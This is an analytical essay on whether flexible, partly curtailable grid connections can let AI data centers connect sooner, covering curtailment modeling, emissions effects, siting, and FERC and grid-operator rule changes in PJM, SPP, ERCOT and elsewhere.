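These site results all assume that only one new data center connects. In an appendix, the team added data centers at all six sites at once and made each one 700 MW. Annual curtailment rose from 0–35 hours per site to 4–166 hours, which is still less than 2% of the year. At the worst site, the shortfall was 24,628 MWh, or 43 times what Hare's batteries can supply on a full charge. Some of the increase comes from the larger size, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of adding several data centers at once. Brancucci and colleagues think six at once is unlikely, but they call for more research on how flexible data centers in one area would affect each other.

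How often a data center has to cut its power use depends partly on how the utility divides the cuts among customers. If the newest customer is always cut first, earlier customers keep their original terms while later ones face more cuts. If all customers share the cuts equally, each new one increases the cuts for everyone already connected, and a battery sized for 35 hours of cuts a year may become too small.

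Rating power lines for the actual weather could offset some of this. Utilities usually rate a line for fixed weather conditions, although it can carry more when it is windy or cold. In a rough calculation with weather-based ratings, Hare needed only three hours of curtailment a year, even at 700 MW.

The best-known estimate of spare generating capacity covers most of the country. In 2025, the Nicholas Institute at Duke University took the hourly demand of 22 grid regions and added a constant new load to each. Whenever the total would exceed the seasonal peak that planners already prepare for, the new load had to give way:

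cut = existing demand + new load − peak

The researchers raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly energy. The regions could take 76 GW at 0.25%, 98 GW at 0.5%, and 126 GW at 1%. PJM had room for 18 GW at 0.5%. The estimate leaves out transmission limits, and the researchers warn that the country will still need new plants and lines.

Under the formula, the cut equals the entire new load in any hour when existing demand alone reaches the peak. A yearly cut of 0.25% could mean 175 hours with an eighth less power or 22 hours with no power. The Duke team found that cuts at that level lasted 1.7 hours on average, and that at least half the new load could keep running in nearly 90% of the affected hours.

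Johnson and colleagues looked at the worst hours instead. They used a national model with 16 regions, kept the power plants as they were in 2024, and placed new load wherever it needed the fewest cuts. The country could add 50 GW of load with less than 0.1% of the energy cut, and no region needed cuts in more than 20 hours a year. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the new load had to drop by more than 90% in at least one hour. Flexible computing has not achieved cuts close to that size, so in those hours a data center would have to shut down or use its own equipment to replace almost all of its grid power.

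This is stronger evidence against flexibility alone than against Jenkins's full proposal. The model runs allow no new power plants, whereas a data center with BYOC has accredited capacity for its firm load and doesn't have to drop to zero.

The paper's results on location are more troubling for Jenkins. Developers' announcements imply about 13 GW of new data centers by 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The model places less than 4 GW there. With 13 GW and no new power plants, the region's data centers would have to use less grid power in more than 550 hours a year. The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched in September 2026, says flexibility could fit about 100 GW onto the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues put the practical total at about half that, even if developers chose the best locations.

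They call their figures upper bounds, mainly because the model ignores transmission limits within each region. But they also assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024. If some did, there is more room than they report.

The benefit of flexibility also depends on whether data centers move work elsewhere or delay it. Khanal and colleagues compared PJM with South Korea and found that PJM gains mostly from moving computing between places. This lowers the system's costs by 6% in 2028 and 19% in 2038, when most of the moved work goes from Virginia to northern Illinois. Delaying work adds little in PJM. Shortening the longest allowed delay from 24 hours to 4 changed costs by less than 0.02%. In Korea, delaying work until midday, when solar power is plentiful, helps more. A company therefore needs data centers in several regions to offer PJM the more valuable kind of flexibility.

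Khanal and colleagues also criticize the Duke estimate for treating flexible load as a block that can simply switch off. In their model, flexibility is less valuable under realistic limits on how deep and long the cuts can be, but the loss of value is large only when data centers give up a great deal of energy. It nearly disappears when cuts stay below 5% of the yearly total, and the cuts in Jenkins's study are far smaller.

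### More use of old coal and gas plants

A data center that avoids peak hours still needs power in the other 99% of hours. Jenkins said on Volts that the generators able to run more are mostly inefficient coal and gas plants that sit idle because they cost more to run. He argues that flexible connections must therefore come with new clean supply.

Other modeling supports his concern. In *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025) modeled data centers that can delay their work by up to 24 hours. In an MIT Climate summary of the same name (2025), they report that this flexibility lowered costs in all three regions they studied. But it raised emissions by up to 3% in the mid-Atlantic and the West, because steadier demand let the remaining coal plants run more evenly. In Texas, where wind and solar are cheap, emissions fell by up to 40%, but that benefit disappeared when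 they assumed renewables cost 30% more.

According to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), flexible data centers reduce the need for new combined-cycle gas plants by 10 to 50% over the next decade. Emissions may rise at first but generally end up lower.

In Jenkins's study, flexible connections barely changed PJM's emission rate. Hare's on-site equipment raised the site's emissions by 6%, while its clean power contracts cut them by 56%. That 56% cut comes from the nearly 2 GW of solar that Hare has to buy to get enough accredited capacity, and few other sites could buy as much. Jenkins says the new supply should "ideally" be clean, but a data center could meet the study's definition of BYOC with gas alone.

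## What do these limits mean for how fast and where AI computing grows?

Developers accept scarce turbines and oversized batteries because opening late costs them more. Atkinson told Roberts that opening a year earlier is worth about $7 billion for each gigawatt of data center. In the PJM model from Jenkins's study, supplying a gigawatt with firm service costs $764 million a year, so a one-year delay costs about as much as nine years of that service. Jenkins told Bloomberg that connecting years earlier means "a lot of revenue and a lot of compute time," as Energy Connects reported. On Volts, he said gaining even one month is worth far more than the costs under discussion.

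Atkinson's figure also explains why she doesn't worry much about the price of batteries. A couple of the study's sites had gas generators, and she said that using batteries instead would cost another $1 billion to $2 billion. She expects an earlier opening to pay that back in under a year. Her two figures may not cover the same amount of computing, since the $7 billion is per gigawatt and the study's data centers are 500 MW each. If the extra cost is for one such site, a year's head start is worth $3.5 billion, and the developer recovers the extra cost if batteries let the site open three and a half to seven months sooner than gas generators would. If the generators could be ready just as soon, the developer would gain no time by paying more.

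Atkinson didn't explain how she got the $7 billion, and her company sells software for connecting data centers quickly. She could mean revenue or profit, and a data center that opens late may earn some of that money later. Her figure holds only if the computers are ready, because a company still waiting for chips gains little from an early connection.

Jenkins pointed out that operators start up a gigawatt data center in stages over two or three years, so they can add capacity as the load grows. If a gigawatt site took two years to build and then grew steadily for three, it would use 300 MW after about 11 months of operation and reach full power in year five, when the quickest of the study's major transmission upgrades would also be finished. The last stage would then wait at most two years for its transmission upgrade, rather than the three to five years in the study's headline result, which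 assumes that the site needs full power as soon as it opens. The earlier stages would still need a flexible connection once their demand exceeded the available firm service.

Jenkins does not appear to have estimated how much the grid slows AI progress itself.

### Where he would build

Jenkins thinks sites with 500 MW or more of spare grid capacity are mostly gone, so he wants developers to look for places where the grid falls short only a few hours a year. He thinks there are probably plenty of these places beyond those in the study. Two of the study's six sites had no transmission shortfall at all, so sites with spare capacity may be less rare than he suggests. He would still want an interconnection study for every site, to rule out those that would need frequent cuts in grid power.

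Some developers build wind, solar and batteries beside the data center, in what Roberts calls a power park. Jenkins said this is possible only in places like West Texas or Oklahoma, where there is room to build a gigawatt of supply in one location. Intersect Power, a developer that Google bought, is doing it at a few sites. Elsewhere, Jenkins would have the data center buy power from plants across the surrounding region.

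By this reasoning, AI computing can keep growing in crowded regions if developers choose their substations well. The national modeling by Johnson and colleagues is less encouraging, since it places less than a third of the data centers announced for the South Atlantic in that region. A paper in *Nature Communications*, which the Salata Institute summarized in August 2026, proposes an alternative to letting developers pick a site and then wait for the utility's answer.

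### Training and inference

On Volts, Jenkins let Atkinson explain how training a model differs from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. She said a training site may run at full power for a long stretch and then stop completely, while power demand at an inference site rises and falls with user activity. Most data centers now running or waiting to connect to the grid do inference or ordinary cloud computing.

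A company can train a model far from its customers because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. But the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so companies usually want them close together, which requires a lot of power in one place. Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, for instance, will train OpenAI's models and draw up to 1.2 GW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Training sites are therefore the best match for Jenkins's power parks.

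Inference can run at smaller sites, but delays matter more, which is a reason to build near users. The winter test described earlier, in which an operator moved live work from Virginia to Illinois, suggests a few hundred miles may not matter much. If that is generally true, a company with data centers in several regions could send users' requests to whichever has spare power, while a company with one site would need batteries or generators.

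### Which regions allow flexible connections

Jenkins's plan works only where a utility agrees to connect a data center on conditional terms. Atkinson said in March 2026 that developers were still building data centers only with fully firm connections. Developers told her they were interested in conditional terms but doubted that any utility would agree, and utilities said the same about developers. Since then, regulators and grid operators have changed or proposed to change many of the rules.

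The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, has gone the furthest. In January 2026 FERC accepted its plan to study large loads within 90 days, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). In June FERC approved a service that lets a data center take non-firm power for up to seven years while it waits for network upgrades, about as long as the slowest major upgrades take in Jenkins's study. SPP also has a faster process for power plants that serve a large load nearby.

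ERCOT in Texas did not yet connect data centers this way, Atkinson told Roberts, who had thought it did. ERCOT lets new power plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they accept cuts to their output when lines are full, an approach it calls connect and manage. It could also curtail some large customers in daily operations. As of March, it was still writing the rules that would let planners count on that curtailment when they decide whether to connect a data center. Works in Progress reports that data centers asking to connect to ERCOT totaled 143.5 GW in October 2025, compared with the region's record demand of 85.9 GW.

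In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to speed up grid connections for large loads. FERC first considered standard national procedures (National Law Review), but on June 18, 2026, it instead ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules or change them. It asked each operator to address, among other things, new transmission services for flexible large loads (FERC). The orders cover loads above 50 megawatts on lines above 69 kilovolts (White & Case).

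FERC did not claim the broad authority over customers' connections considered in the original proposal, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, so Jenkins's complaint that every transmission owner has its own procedure may still be valid. But FERC may yet go further. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

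PJM has had the hardest time. Its independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them, and had called the idea that data centers would interrupt their work and so need no new generation "a regulatory fiction." PJM's board instead chose to make large loads bring their own capacity or accept curtailment (RTO Insider). Jenkins's plan is similar, but he presents it as a deal that developers would accept in return for speed. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). These legal objections make it harder for PJM to impose flexibility, but they don't show that flexibility fails as engineering.

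In November, PJM tried again, proposing to study new power plants and large loads together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). It also wants to offer more customers three services that FERC had ordered it to create for data centers beside power plants. One service is firm up to a contracted amount and another is non-firm. A customer that could combine these two would have something close to Jenkins's flexible grid connection.

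PJM's customers on these services would have to cut their use within five minutes of an order, according to Michael Gayed, an investment newsletter writer who reviewed the filings from all six operators in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026). PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second. Atkinson estimates that losing 300 MW for 120 days would cost nearly $700 million. Few developers would take that risk without batteries, which can respond within seconds.

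Four other operators proposed prices at which they would automatically cut power to non-firm customers. Gayed gives $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO (which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South), $200 in New York and $250 in New England. SPP's price is below the roughly $40 that data centers pay for an average megawatt-hour in the PJM model from Jenkins's study. If SPP applies its trigger to the ordinary wholesale price, a flexible data center there could face cuts far more often than the 1% of hours Jenkins talks about.

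These November filings were all still proposals in early December, and PJM's already had opponents. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members include companies the combined queue is supposed to help, argues that the queue would slow down both power plants and customers (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*).

### Is power the main limit?

Works in Progress agrees with Jenkins that power holds back AI, but blames procedure almost entirely. It argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble connecting them and the plants that supply them. The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The magazine blames the first-come, first-served queue, in which valuable projects wait behind speculative ones. It would auction places in a faster line and, like Jenkins, let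 flexible data centers connect early. It says a data center can't be large, quick to connect and served by firm power all at once.

Some of the magazine's own evidence points to a real shortage. PJM could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand, and ERCOT forecasts that it will fall short in the summer of 2028. Works in Progress could argue that the queue helped cause the shortage, since it says PJM's suppliers would have paid 63% less for capacity in 2025 if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in the queue for five years or more had been running. But better procedures won't speed up the production of gas turbines or make PJM count on more of a solar farm's output.

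Heads of big AI companies also say power is the problem. Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicting that every future data center will be "power-limited." Huang's view is notable because Nvidia sells the chips that would otherwise be the obvious bottleneck. He also has a commercial reason to say it, since customers short of power will pay more for chips that do more work per watt.

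Companies' actions are better evidence. When xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It would not have needed them if it had been short of chips. Still, this was one company in 2024, and another may be waiting for chips or electrical equipment. Because a data center needs power, chips and electrical equipment before it can open, faster grid connections will help only until something else runs short, and Atkinson's $7 billion a year would shrink accordingly.

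Local opposition can stop a project that has both power and chips. In March, Jenkins said that, climate aside, most people worried mainly about how data centers would affect their own electricity bills. He thinks developers can address this by using flexible connections and paying for their own capacity, but the experience of Verrus, a company that builds flexible data centers, suggests otherwise. Its designs use batteries instead of diesel generators, need little water and run more quietly. Roberts (2026) reports in *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center* that both of its proposed sites, in Michigan and Oregon, still face fierce local opposition.

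The investment firm SOSV later invited Jenkins to discuss the subject at an online event. In the undated notice, *The Energy Transition Deferred*, Agarwal writes that roughly 70% of Americans oppose data centers in their own communities, but doesn't name a poll. Agarwal also writes that the bottleneck is power rather than chips, then asks whether the real trouble might be "contracts and consent." Those are the organizer's words, not Jenkins's. But if the 70% figure is even roughly right, it is a problem for his advice on location, because a developer who needs one of the few substations where the grid is strained for only a handful of hours can't easily move to a town with less opposition.

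The best way to test these rival explanations would be to count the data centers that opened behind schedule in 2026 and record the cause of each delay. The evidence from PJM is only indirect. Its utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads in 2026, and analysts at Jefferies said that a purchase PJM had planned as a backstop for data center demand might shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Developers may have given up on sites that couldn't get power, which would support Jenkins. Or the utilities may have removed projects from their forecasts that nobody was ever going to build, in which case the shortage was smaller than it looked.
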